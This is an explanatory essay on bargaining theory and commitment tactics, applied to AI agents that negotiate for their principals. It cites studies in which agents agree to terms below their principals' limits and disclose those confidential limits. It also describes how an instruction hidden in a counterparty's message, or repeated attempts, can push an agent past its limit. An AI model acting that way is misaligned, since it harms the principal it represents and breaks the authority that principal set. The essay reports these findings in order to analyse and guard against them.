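# Agreement-seeking AI agents facing committed hardliners, walk-away threats and exploding offers

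## Bargaining over a surplus, and what it means for an agent to seek agreement

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from a deal settle its terms, including how to divide the gain. People bargain over wages, tariffs, legal settlements and house sales. Some people and firms now delegate bargaining to an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that can hold a conversation and take actions such as accepting an offer. The person or organisation the agent bargains for is its principal, and the other side is its counterparty. An agent that is eager to close deals may be easy to exploit for a counterparty that refuses to concede. Whether it is depends on what "eager to close" means, and defining that requires a few terms from bargaining theory.

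### One house, many prices

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $16,000 to its owner. The prices come from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), in which the buyer values the house at $20,000 and tries to get it for $16,000. Schelling gave no minimum for the seller, so the owner's $16,000 valuation is an addition.

Each side has a reservation value, the worst terms it should accept, because it would do better with no deal than with anything worse. The buyer's is $20,000 and the seller's is $16,000. The $4,000 between them is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. At $17,000 the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer $3,000; at $19,500 the seller gains $3,500 and the buyer $500. The price changes how the two sides split the surplus but not its size. The prices from $16,000 to $20,000 make up the zone of possible agreement.

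A party's reservation value depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if it leaves the negotiation. If the seller here leaves, she keeps a house worth $16,000 to her. If a second buyer made a firm offer of $17,000, she should accept no less from the first, and the surplus would shrink to $3,000.

If a zone exists but the talks end without a sale, that is a breakdown, and it destroys the whole $4,000. If the house had been worth only $15,000 to the buyer, no price would have suited both sides, so leaving would have been correct and not a breakdown. As the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *zone of possible agreement* page points out, a negotiator can go wrong either by agreeing when it is unwise or by walking away from a deal that would have helped both sides.

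Schelling argued that nothing in the situation determines which price the buyer and seller will settle on: "There is no resting place." Suppose the seller insists on $18,000. The buyer knows that she would accept $17,500 rather than lose the sale, but she knows that he would pay $18,500 rather than lose the house, and each knows that the other knows. The same is true of any other price in the range, because at least one party would have been willing to retreat from it.

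*Splitting a Pie*, by Connell and Rasmusen, analyses the simplest game-theory model of bargaining. Two players simultaneously name the share of a pie that each wants, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole pie is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own demand. An even split is an equilibrium, but so is everything for one player and nothing for the other, because the player with nothing would still get nothing by demanding more. To single out one division, theorists have had to add assumptions to this model. John Nash derived an even split from a list of conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. Ariel Rubinstein modelled alternating offers and got close to an even split, with a small advantage for whoever offers first. A hardliner tries to determine the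 division in another way, by being or appearing immovable.

### The agreement bonus

An agreement-seeking agent is one that values reaching a deal as such, beyond what the terms are worth to its principal. Write b for the extra value that it places on closing, the agreement bonus. If the agent is selling the house at price p, its payoff is

(p − $16,000) + b if it sells, and 0 if it does not.

The agent therefore accepts any price down to $16,000 − b. With b = $1,000 it accepts $15,000, where the bonus exactly offsets the $1,000 loss on the terms. (The agent is indifferent at that price, and by convention an indifferent agent accepts.) Its principal, who gets no bonus, ends up $1,000 worse off than without the deal. A buying agent with the same bonus would pay up to $21,000. An agent fits the definition if it chooses as if closing were worth b, whether or not it feels anything about agreement.

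A seller can lose in two different ways, and the first, giving up nearly all of the surplus, can happen without a bonus of this kind. Suppose the buyer really cannot pay more than $16,100 and the seller knows it. A seller with no bonus will still take the $100, leaving the buyer $3,900 of the $4,000, and will have made no mistake. This can happen to any agent that prefers a little to nothing, however shrewd, and only a seller willing to forgo money out of spite would avoid it.

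The other loss is accepting terms below the reservation value, such as the $15,000 sale. A seller who understands her position and cares only about the terms won't accept such an offer, however firm the buyer is, because she can keep the house. This loss requires either a bonus or an error in which the agent loses track of its minimum, gets the arithmetic wrong or misreads the offer.

A bonus also makes the first loss more likely, because an agent that fails to reach agreement loses the bonus too. Suppose the buyer has offered $17,000, and the seller's agent is deciding whether to hold out for $18,000 at the risk that the buyer leaves for good. Without a bonus, the agent compares a sure gain of $1,000 with a chance of $2,000, so holding out is worthwhile if the buyer will give in more than half the time. With b = $1,000, the comparison is between a sure $2,000 and a chance of $3,000, so the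 buyer must give in more than two thirds of the time. With b = $10,000, the figure is about 92%. An agent with a large bonus will rarely find it worthwhile to test whether a counterparty would really walk away, even if it never sells below $16,000.

Schelling noted this in a footnote. He observed that in the textbook case, settling at one's minimum is no better than not settling. If the alternative is a sale at exactly $16,000, the seller of the house loses nothing when talks break down. Often, though, the worst outcome a party is free to accept is still much better than stalemate. The party's overriding aim may then be to stop the other side from mistakenly committing itself to a position beyond what the party can accept. Schelling added that even the textbook case becomes somewhat like this when agents do the bargaining and their rewards are "more dependent on whether agreement is reached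 than on how favorable the terms" are. The footnote covers the fear of stalemate but not the sale at $15,000, which can happen only if the agent is also free to go below its principal's minimum.

Estate agents are a real case. In the United States, the selling agent typically kept about 1.5% of the price, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a digest of work by the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson. On the $16,000 house, that is $240 for a sale at the lowest acceptable price and $300 for a sale at the highest. The agent therefore earns at least $240 from any acceptable sale, but at most $60 more by bargaining for a higher price. If a failed sale pays the agent nothing, the commission amounts to an agreement bonus of b = $16,000, and mainly the owner's right to refuse keeps such an agent from taking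 any offer.

Levitt and Syverson studied 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 in which estate agents sold their own homes. After they allowed for location, features and condition, the agents' own homes stayed on the market almost 10 days longer than other homes and sold for about 3.7% more. This is consistent with agents pressing clients to settle early but waiting for better offers on their own homes. The price gap was wider in neighbourhoods of mixed housing (4.3% against 2.3%), where it was harder for owners to judge a fair price from past sales, but houses there may also differ more in ways the data missed.

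### Bonus or error?

Even people who earn no commission for agreeing sometimes accept deals worse than their alternatives. Negotiation researchers call this the agreement bias. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) lists two explanations, which match the bonus and the error described earlier. People may value agreement in itself, or they may fail to process all the relevant information.

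The Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No* describes seven experiments by Ece Tuncel and colleagues that provide the cleanest evidence for a bonus. In one, 561 people chose between two ways to divide money with an anonymous partner, such as $35 for themselves and $40 for the partner, or $40 for themselves and $36 for the partner. When the options were labelled "Option A" and "Option B", about 15% chose the one that was worse for them, perhaps out of generosity or inattention. When the worse option was labelled "Agreement" and the other "Impasse", about 30% chose it. The labels alone caused the 15-point increase, and people who accepted $35 because of the label acted as if agreement were worth at least $5 to them.

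There is also evidence that people accept bad deals by mistake. Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010), in *The agreement bias in negotiation*, compared individuals with teams in negotiations that had no zone of possible agreement. Adding a single teammate made people better at refusing, and it helped most in the role with the most information to process, which suggests faulty judgment. But individuals also seemed more agreeable than teams, and agreeable behaviour was associated with a greater likelihood of a deal, which suggests a wish to be liked. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, which reports two experiments on a property sale that the parties should have abandoned, likewise found that teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than individuals. So we can't tell from a bad deal alone why an agent accepted it. An agent with a bonus for agreement should accept offers down to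 a fairly steady distance below its minimum, whereas errors should be more scattered and include refusals of some good offers.

### How an AI agent might acquire a bonus

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which tend to favour helpful and pleasant replies. Such training might lead a model to treat agreement as success and refusal as poor service. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, blame general-purpose models' bad bargaining on training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report that existing models, when buying, often put reaching agreement ahead of economic gain. Neither remark isolates the cause, because a model that concedes early may simply bargain badly,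 without placing any extra value on agreement.

Developers who train a model specifically to negotiate have to specify its reward for each outcome, so any bonus for reaching agreement is visible in the formula. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) scored their selling agents from 0 for the worst feasible contract to 1 for the best, and gave −0.3 for no deal, so failing to agree was worse than accepting the worst contract. On the $4,000 range of the house example, that is a bonus of $1,200. The bonus could not lead to a sale below the minimum, because the set-up included no such contract. It could only make the agents more averse to ending without a deal.

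In Bergemann and colleagues' reward, the part that measured gains was zero both for walking away and for a deal at a loss, so a sale at $15,000 would have scored no worse than keeping the house. Strictly, this removes the penalty for a loss and adds no bonus for agreement, but they attribute their trained models' drift towards closing deals to it. Liu and colleagues gave zero for walking away and a negative reward for a purchase over budget, so b = 0 in their design.

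Scoring can have the same effect as training if developers choose models by their scores. The obvious score is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. If one selling agent always closes at $16,000, and another gets $18,500 nine times in ten and loses the buyer the tenth time, the deal rate ranks the first agent higher, at 100% against 90%. But if $16,000 is the least their principals would accept, the first agent's principal gains nothing, while the second's gains $2,250 on average. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models had deal rates close to the maximum but still differed in how much surplus they won. It therefore counts agreement as a failure when no acceptable deal exists, which tests "exit discipline", or whether an agent reliably leaves when it should. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) went further and screened out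 models that could not reliably walk away from a sale with no zone of possible agreement.

People counted agreements as successes long before language models existed. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 teaching exercises on negotiation and found 3,055 words that indicated agreement and 232 that indicated its absence. Outside the classroom, 55% of 25 million negotiations on eBay ended without a deal.

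Training or scoring may give AI agents an agreement bonus, but this is still a hypothesis, and it has to explain why the five large models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament rarely accepted terms below their reservation values. That result suggests that any bonus in those models was small or that explicit instructions limited its effect.

### Three tactics and a question

A hardliner has three main tactics. It can name one price and refuse to move, and if possible commit to that price by making retreat impossible or damaging for itself. It can threaten to walk away unless it gets its terms. Or it can set an artificial deadline with an exploding offer, such as one that expires tonight although the house will be just as good tomorrow.

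Will a counterparty regularly take most of the surplus from an agreement-seeking agent by using these tactics? How much of that could it have taken from any agent that prefers a little to nothing?

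## Commitment: how binding oneself can win the surplus

Schelling looked to tactics to explain why a house sells for $16,500 and not $19,000, since nothing in the situation explains it. He argued that a party can win by giving up its freedom to retreat, provided the other side can see that it has done so: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a one-page memoir from 1993, Schelling recalled that the idea of binding oneself came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory ("not the book itself"). He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice, before he wrote it up at Yale. Cooperative game theory in the 1950s had assumed away the problem of how people make promises and threats binding. Myerson (2009), in *Learning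 from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling with a vital role in turning the field towards this problem.

### A bet against oneself

The buyer in Schelling's example values the house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing. If he likes the house because it is a short walk from his firm, he could move the firm elsewhere, which would make the house worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

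A bet works better. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house, and he shows the contract to the seller. Buying at $16,000 still gains him $4,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather leave, and the same is true at every price above $16,000. The seller can therefore no longer hope that the buyer will give in.

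The forfeit has to be larger than what the buyer would gain by conceding. If he had bet only $3,000, he would still come out ahead at any price below $17,000, and a seller who worked this out could hold out for nearly that much. He should also leave the seller some gain. If the house is worth $16,000 to her, she is indifferent to selling at exactly that price, so a careful buyer would set the limit at $16,100.

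Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before an accident, one party may become unable to prevent it while the other still can. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and a second driver realises this, the second driver has to yield. The buyer's bet likewise leaves the final decision to the seller, after the buyer has arranged the incentives so that she will decide in his favour.

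To set practical difficulties aside, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the two sides there know each other's reservation values, the first to commit wins. A buyer who commits first by saying "$16,000, cross my heart" pays $16,000, and a seller who commits first to $19,000 receives $19,000. If only some people treat the words as binding, and everyone knows who they are, those people have the advantage, because a price named by anyone else isn't binding.

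### Testing the premises

The argument that the buyer wins rests on four premises:

1. The buyer cannot undo the commitment, or would lose more by breaking it than he would gain from the deal.
2. The seller sees the commitment and understands it.
3. The seller has not already committed to a higher price.
4. The seller prefers a small gain to none.

If all four conditions hold, she accepts. None of them requires her to be weak, naive or fond of agreement. The argument applies to any rational agent that prefers $100 to nothing, so a hardliner taking most of the surplus from an AI agent does not by itself show that the agent was seeking agreement.

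Each premise can fail, and Schelling supplied most of the exceptions. One premise is that the buyer cannot undo the bet, but the third party can release the buyer from it. The third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000. The seller can therefore offer him, say, $100 to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. He should accept, since a sale at $16,000 would earn him nothing. If the seller and the buyer then settle at $18,000, she is $1,900 better off than if she had sold at $16,000. The third party might hold out for more, since his release is worth so much to her. The bet moves part of the negotiation to somebody else, who may be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. The buyer can strengthen it by betting with so many people that the seller can't practically get a release from each of them, or by dealing with an institution whose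 business depends on never renegotiating.

A clever argument can also free a committed party, a method that Schelling called casuistry. Suppose the seller offers the house for $16,000 and the garden furniture for $2,000. The buyer can accept without technically breaking his word. Schelling's example was a wage demand that the parties settle with fringe benefits, which nobody can convert exactly into wages. A way out that is visible from the start weakens the commitment and so hurts the party that made it. The party offering the way out also has to be modest about its victory. The buyer won't make a concession that would expose him as a bluffer in every later dealing, so the seller should help him argue that he never retreated.

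The second premise fails if the buyer never shows the seller the contract. He then has to refuse a sale at $17,000 that he would have liked, and he has done nothing to change the seller's mind. Real commitments are seldom as clear as a signed bet. Schelling described union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 but persuade their members that the firm could pay $2 and that negotiators who don't get close to $2 are incompetent. The officials then can't accept much less without losing their positions. But neither side knows exactly how strong this commitment is. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and he concluded that who can commit, and how convincingly, is mainly an empirical question.

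If the seller has already committed to $19,000, the buyer's bet only guarantees that there will be no sale. Schelling also allowed that she might be "enraged" and withhold the house out of spite rather than accept a small gain. The buyer can make this less likely by demanding less, but that gives up part of what the tactic was supposed to win.

The example also assumes that the buyer knows the seller's minimum. If she already has a firm offer of $17,000 from someone else, the buyer's commitment loses him a house that he would happily have bought for $18,000. Schelling warned that all his real examples carried this risk of committing to more than the other side could concede. A bargainer who leaks her minimum removes that risk for her opponent.

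### What a known wish for agreement adds

A bonus for agreement lets the committed buyer aim below the principal's minimum, if the agent is free to sell there. It also means his commitment can be less convincing. An agent with b = $10,000 should take $17,000 rather than hold out for $18,000 if it sees more than a one-in-twelve chance that the buyer is not bluffing. The buyer hardly needs the bet against an agent that eager, because a firm tone may be enough.

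The most damaging effect is on the agent's own ability to take a stand. Schelling's example was the United States government negotiating over tariffs or the uses of foreign aid. If the executive branch is free to get the best arrangement it can, he wrote, it may concede controversial points because its partners "know, or believe obstinately," that it would rather concede than end the talks. The belief does this harm even if it is false. The partners have no reason to move first, since waiting has always worked. Schelling's remedy was to take power away from the negotiators. If a law fixes their position, and Congress evidently won't reconvene in time to change it, their partners can see that pressing them is useless.

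A known agreement-seeker is like the non-member in the "cross my heart" culture. It can say "$19,000", but everyone will take that as an opening bid. This makes commitment a safer tactic for the other side. Suppose the two would otherwise settle at $18,000, which gains the buyer $2,000. Committing to $16,100 gains him $3,900 if the seller yields and nothing if she doesn't, so it leaves him better off on average only if the chance that she yields is above about 51%. That is a real gamble against an unknown person, but it carries almost no risk against an agent with a reputation for always closing.

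Published tests could give AI models such a reputation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts, and all 1,440 negotiations between leading models from different developers ended in agreement. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus, compared with 43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 48% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Qwen3-Max's low share may reflect poor bargaining rather than a tendency to seek agreement, but either would give a buyer reason to push harder.

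### Sending someone who cannot concede

Schelling's remedy for the United States is a form of delegation, and he gave a commercial example. A board of directors has authorised its buying agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this. The agent wins for the same reason as the man with the bet. A messenger who carries an offer to a distant place has the same advantage if the other side can see that he can't consult anyone before time runs out.

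A principal can also choose a delegate whose incentives differ from her own. Economists call this strategic delegation when she chooses the delegate for the effect his known motives will have on the other side. In Schelling's example, a private citizen settling a car accident out of court can't threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company can, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident.

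With an agreement bonus of b, a seller's agent accepts any price down to $16,000 − b. A seller who could choose b and prove her choice to the buyer would make it negative. With b = −$3,000, the agent dislikes closing enough to refuse any price below $19,000. A buyer who values the house at $20,000 and has not committed himself will pay that, and the seller, who doesn't share the agent's dislike, gains $3,000. If the house is worth only $18,000 to him, the agent loses her a deal with a surplus of $2,000. A seller who uses an agreement-seeking agent is delegating in the wrong direction strategically, because the agent is more willing to concede than she is.

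Liang and Xu tested something close to this choice. The prompts in their main experiment gave each agent a discount factor, which sets how fast a deal loses value with delay. A deal loses 10% of its value each round at a discount factor of 0.9, and 60% at 0.4. Both agents knew both discount factors. Nine models each bargained against a copy of themselves. On average, buyers took 71% of the surplus when they were the more patient side, with the higher discount factor, and 40% when they were the less patient side.

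A principal can tell her agent that she is more or less patient than she really is. Liang and Xu varied the patience figure in one agent's prompt, held the counterparty's at 0.9, and calculated what the principal would have earned given her true figure. For sellers whose true figure was 0.7, overstating it as 0.9 gave the best average result with seven of the nine models. Results for buyers were less predictable. When their true figure was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average with a lower number in the prompt, so making an agent as stubborn as possible does not always increase the principal's earnings.

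The counterparties in this experiment treated the stated number as a fact. In a real market, both principals could write 0.9, and neither would have much reason to believe the other. The experiment shows what a principal can gain by choosing her agent's motives if the counterparty believes the number she states, but not how she could make that number credible.

### When software binds

An AI agent's closest equivalent to the directors' resolution is a limit that its principal sets, either in the prompt or as a check in the surrounding code. Such a limit works as a commitment only if the counterparty can't talk the agent out of it, the principal can't easily change it, and the counterparty knows both facts.

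AI agents keep fairly well to limits set in their prompts. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for consumers over refunds, medical bills, private sales and similar matters. Each prompt set a limit that the agent must never go below. Fifteen of the models agreed to terms below it in at most 6% of episodes. The two smallest Qwen models did so in 13% and 26%. Limits held less well when the principal tightened them during the talks, with 15% of later agreements falling below the new limit.

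Liu also varied the counterparty's language. A false deadline or an invented company rule hardly changed how often the agents breached any of their duties, including keeping secrets and asking for approval. An instruction to the agent hidden in the counterparty's message raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found mixed results in consumer bargaining. All the buying agents stayed within budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, but OpenAI's o4-mini, which otherwise made no errors, occasionally agreed to sell below cost under extreme price pressure.

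A commitment works only if the counterparty believes that pushing is hopeless, so a failure rate low enough to satisfy the principal may still ruin it. Suppose an agent abandons its limit in 3% of conversations, and the other side can keep starting new ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 78%. Software can keep trying long after a human hardliner would have stopped from fatigue or embarrassment.

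A check in code is harder to get round, since it blocks any acceptance beyond the limit, whatever the counterparty has persuaded the model to do. When Liu added such a check to one model, it stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which accepted loss-making contracts in 19% of negotiations. The leading models never accepted one when playing against themselves. But a check will still pass the house at $16,000 with $2,000 of garden furniture if the programmer wrote it to test only the price.

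Neither kind of limit wins any surplus if the principal sets it at her reservation value and keeps it secret. Zhang and colleagues instruct their buying agent never to accept a price above the reservation value and never to reveal that value. This is sensible protection against a bad deal, but a commitment in Schelling's sense has to be visible to the other side. Announcing the reservation value wouldn't help either. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that won 70% of the available surplus on average. When it also stated its reservation value, in one added sentence, it won nothing, because the scripted counterparty offered exactly that value and held to it. Liu notes that current language models bargain less aggressively and often fail to use such information. Suppose a seller's true minimum is $16,000. If her agent announces "I can't go below $16,000", it gives away the surplus. If it announces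 $19,000 and the buyer believes it, it wins $3,000. The language models in Liu's study stated their principals' limits in between 2% and 80% of episodes, which gives a hardliner the information it needs to commit safely.

A commitment also depends on whether the principal can easily relax it. Schelling's directors could not meet for months, but Liu's agents could use one turn to consult their principals, and the simulated principals approved any offer at or above their true minimum. A counterparty that understood this would treat the threshold for asking permission as an opening position. Someone who can edit a prompt in ten seconds is in much the same situation as those principals. The time lock on a bank vault, which Schelling mentioned, works because nobody present can open it, and a software limit would need something similar to stop its owner from changing it.

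The counterparty also has to know that the agent is bound. It normally sees only messages, and any agent can write that its code forbids a concession. One possible proof is remote attestation, in which a protected part of a computer chip runs the program and issues evidence of which program it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that this works even though the party checking the evidence cannot inspect the machine. However, Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list attacks that extract secrets from the hardware by observing timing and memory use.

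Signed authorisations are another way to commit. Under AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, a user signs a mandate on a trusted screen, and the merchant verifies that the shopping agent has approval to buy the particular items. Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, describes these mandates as cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. If a mandate set a ceiling of $16,000, a seller could read it much as Schelling's seller reads the directors' resolution.

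But signatures and attestation are better at making a commitment visible than at making it permanent. A signature proves only what the user has authorised so far, and she may sign a higher ceiling five minutes later. Attestation can show that this agent will never pay more than $16,000, but not that its owner won't start a second agent with a higher limit tomorrow.

### Agents that read each other's code

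*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it betrays gets 0. In a single ordinary round, both should defect. But if both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one, otherwise defect", each gets 3, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. Each player has committed to cooperate on the condition that the other has made the same commitment. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives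 an example of conditional commitment without software, in which sellers pledge to match their competitors' prices.

The copying program is fragile, because an extra space in one version would make both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. They also cite a general result by Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the concept of program equilibrium. Any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone can be a program equilibrium. This is rather discouraging for bargaining, because in the house example it allows every price from $16,000 to $20,000. Readable code makes commitments credible, but it doesn't single out a price if both sides submit their programs at the same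 moment. If one program is fixed first, and the other side reads it before writing its own, the first side has the same advantage as whoever says "cross my heart" first.

The other side must also read the code correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict from the code whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent. The best of these 2025 models, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed revealing names and comments. So a model can understand a commitment written in plain code, though these were not bargaining programs. A commitment in a language model's parameters is harder to check, because nobody can read parameters the way they read a program.

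### Delegates that forget

A poor memory may also make an agent firmer. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, models a bargainer who can't tell how far the talks have progressed, and proves that such a bargainer behaves like one who chose a fixed rule in advance and kept to it. A bargainer can fit this description without forgetting anything, as when a committee with a standing mandate knows the date but has no separate rule for the last day. An AI agent with one acceptance rule for the whole negotiation fits the description too.

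The house example shows how this could help. Suppose the buyer makes all the offers, there are two rounds, delay costs nothing, and only two prices are possible, $17,000 and $19,000. An ordinary seller would take $17,000 in the last round, because the alternative is nothing. The buyer knows this and never offers more, so the seller gains $1,000 and the buyer gains $3,000. A seller who can't tell the rounds apart must treat every offer of $17,000 alike. In one equilibrium of Wittbrodt's model, she accepts it a third of the time. If the talks reach the last round, the buyer can offer $19,000 and gain $1,000 for certain, or offer $17,000 for a one-in-three chance of gaining $3,000. The two options are worth the same to him on average, and in that round he offers the higher price 40% of the time.

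With these numbers, the seller's average gain rises from $1,000 to $1,267 and the buyer's falls from $3,000 to $1,667. The rest of the surplus is lost because 27% of the negotiations end without a deal. The seller is not sure to gain, because the same model has other equilibria. In one, she always accepts $17,000 at once, and in another, the buyer always offers $19,000.

The advantage also depends on the gap between the two prices. If the buyer can offer any amount and delay is costly, he can always offer a little less today than he would concede tomorrow, and the seller will accept to avoid waiting. Wittbrodt shows that this undercutting continues until the seller has no bargaining power left, at least when the buyer's offers don't depend on what happened earlier. Most bargaining over money is closer to this case.

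Schlegel and Sun give forgetting a stronger role. A carpet seller asks $10,000 for a rug he values at $2,000. The customer values it at $12,000 and has offered $4,000. Each suspects that the other may be too stubborn ever to move, so both wait. The customer then takes a hypothetical pill, in front of the seller, that keeps erasing his memory of how long he has waited. Every moment now looks the same to him, so if he isn't willing to concede now, he never will be. In the equilibrium they construct, the seller recognizes this and accepts the $4,000 offer, which gives the customer $8,000 of the $10,000 surplus. They assume that only the customer has the pill.

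For a language model, taking the pill means deleting the conversation, and designers have other reasons to build agents that forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that deletes what it learned about patients who turned out to be unsuitable blood donors. Forgetting is hard to prove, because an agent can claim to have forgotten while its operator keeps a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun rely on the same protected hardware to rule that out.

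## Apparent irrationality: bargaining with someone who may be stubborn

Schelling imagined a man who turns up at a stranger's house and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he is given $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. If he seemed calm, the householder would assume that he had thought the threat through and would not carry it out. Schelling concluded that a sophisticated negotiator "may find it difficult to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man".

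Unlike the house buyer with a $5,000 bet, who could show the seller a contract, the man at the door has no proof and relies on the householder's doubt about what he will do. Real stubbornness, pretended stubbornness and the seller's belief that a buyer might be stubborn are easy to confuse. A really stubborn buyer refuses to go above his price even if he loses the house, while a pretender is willing to pay more if the act fails. The seller sees the same behaviour from both, so her decision depends on how likely she thinks it is that the buyer means it. Pretending works only if some buyers really are stubborn, because otherwise nobody would believe the pretender.

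Even the buyer may not know whether his stubbornness is a pretence. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer admits that he would pay $20,000 but says he is resolved not to go above $16,000. If he feels resolved because he expects the seller to give in, and she does, he can honestly say afterwards that he wasn't fooling, though nobody finds out what he would have done if she had refused.

Developers can tell a language model to put on such an act. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tested seven prompts against one another in a buyer–seller game. Earlier research had found that "desperate" and "cunning" personas bargained well, but no prompt did best against every opponent in this test.

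### A waiting game

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) gives the standard model of this situation. Two sides are dividing a surplus of 1. With probability z_i, side i is a stubborn type, which always demands the share a_i and never takes less. Otherwise it is rational and can imitate the stubborn type. Each side knows its own type but only the probability that the other is stubborn. The two demands add up to more than 1, so there is no deal unless one side gives way. At any moment a rational side can accept the other's terms or keep waiting, and side i loses a fraction r_i of the deal's value per unit of time it waits.

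Suppose the buyer (side 1) and the seller (side 2) of the house are bargaining over the $4,000 surplus. The buyer offers $17,600 and the seller asks for $18,400, so each is seeking 60% of the surplus, or $2,400. Delay costs each of them 10% a week. There is a 10% chance that the buyer is stubborn and a 1% chance that the seller is.

A rational seller could accept now and gain $1,600. Waiting costs her 10% of that, or $160 a week. If the buyer gives way, she gains $2,400, which is $800 more. Waiting is therefore worth exactly what it costs if the buyer gives way at a rate of 160/800, or 0.2 a week, which is about a 3% chance each day. If he gave way more slowly than that, she would accept at once. If he gave way faster, she would always wait a little longer, and he would do better to concede immediately than to drag things out. So once the waiting has begun, he has to give way at exactly the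 rate that leaves her indifferent. In general, side i gives way at the rate

r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_1 + a_2 − 1),

where j is the other side. The top of the fraction is what j loses per unit of time by not accepting, and the bottom is what j gains if i gives way. In this example the seller's rate is also 0.2.

Only rational bargainers give way, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If that probability grows continuously at a rate of 0.2 per week, the buyer's would climb from 10% to certainty in 11.5 weeks. The seller's starts at 1% and would take 23 weeks.

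These two dates have to coincide. Suppose that after 11.5 weeks the buyer was certainly stubborn but the seller might still be rational. A rational seller would then give in immediately. A rational buyer would expect this and stop giving way in the last few days, rather than continue at a rate of 0.2 per week. The dates match only if the seller gives in at the very start with probability 0.9. Out of 100 sellers, 90 accept $17,600 immediately. One of the remaining ten is stubborn, so a seller who is still holding out is now 10% likely to be stubborn, the same as the buyer, and the two probabilities rise together.

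A rational buyer gains $2,320 on average, from a 90% chance of $2,400 and a 10% chance of a contest worth $1,600 to him. A rational seller expects $1,600, the same as she would get by accepting at once. The talks fail for good only if both sides are stubborn, which happens once in a thousand negotiations. The seller in this example has no agreement bonus. She does badly because the buyer has less reason to suspect her of being stubborn than she has to suspect him.

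### Why the hardliner gets 60% and not everything

If only one seller in 10,000 were stubborn, the seller would give in at once 99.9% of the time. But the price would still be $17,600, because that is what the buyer demanded. To do better, he has to demand a lower price, which makes him less convincing. A seller who is offered less loses less by waiting and gains more if the buyer gives in. To keep her indifferent between accepting and waiting, he therefore has to give in more slowly, so holding out for a week is weaker evidence that he is stubborn.

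The table shows what happens if the seller keeps asking for $18,400 and the chances of stubbornness stay at 10% and 1% whatever the buyer offers.

| Buyer's offer | Share he demands | Who gives in at once | Rational buyer's average gain | Rational seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17,600 | 60% | Seller, 90% of the time | $2,320 | $1,600 |
| $17,200 | 70% | Seller, 78% of the time | $2,541 | $1,200 |
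| $16,800 | 80% | Nobody | $1,600 | $800 |
| $16,400 | 90% | Buyer, 68% of the time | $1,600 | $1,768 |

Making a greedier demand helps up to about 70% and then backfires. The seller's 1% chance of being stubborn protects her from the $16,400 offer. If that chance were one in 10,000, neither side would give in immediately. If it were one in a million, she would accept $16,400 immediately 99% of the time. Abreu and Gul prove more generally that as one side's chance of being stubborn approaches zero while the other side's stays fixed, a rational player on that other side ends up with the greediest demand that any of its stubborn types makes.

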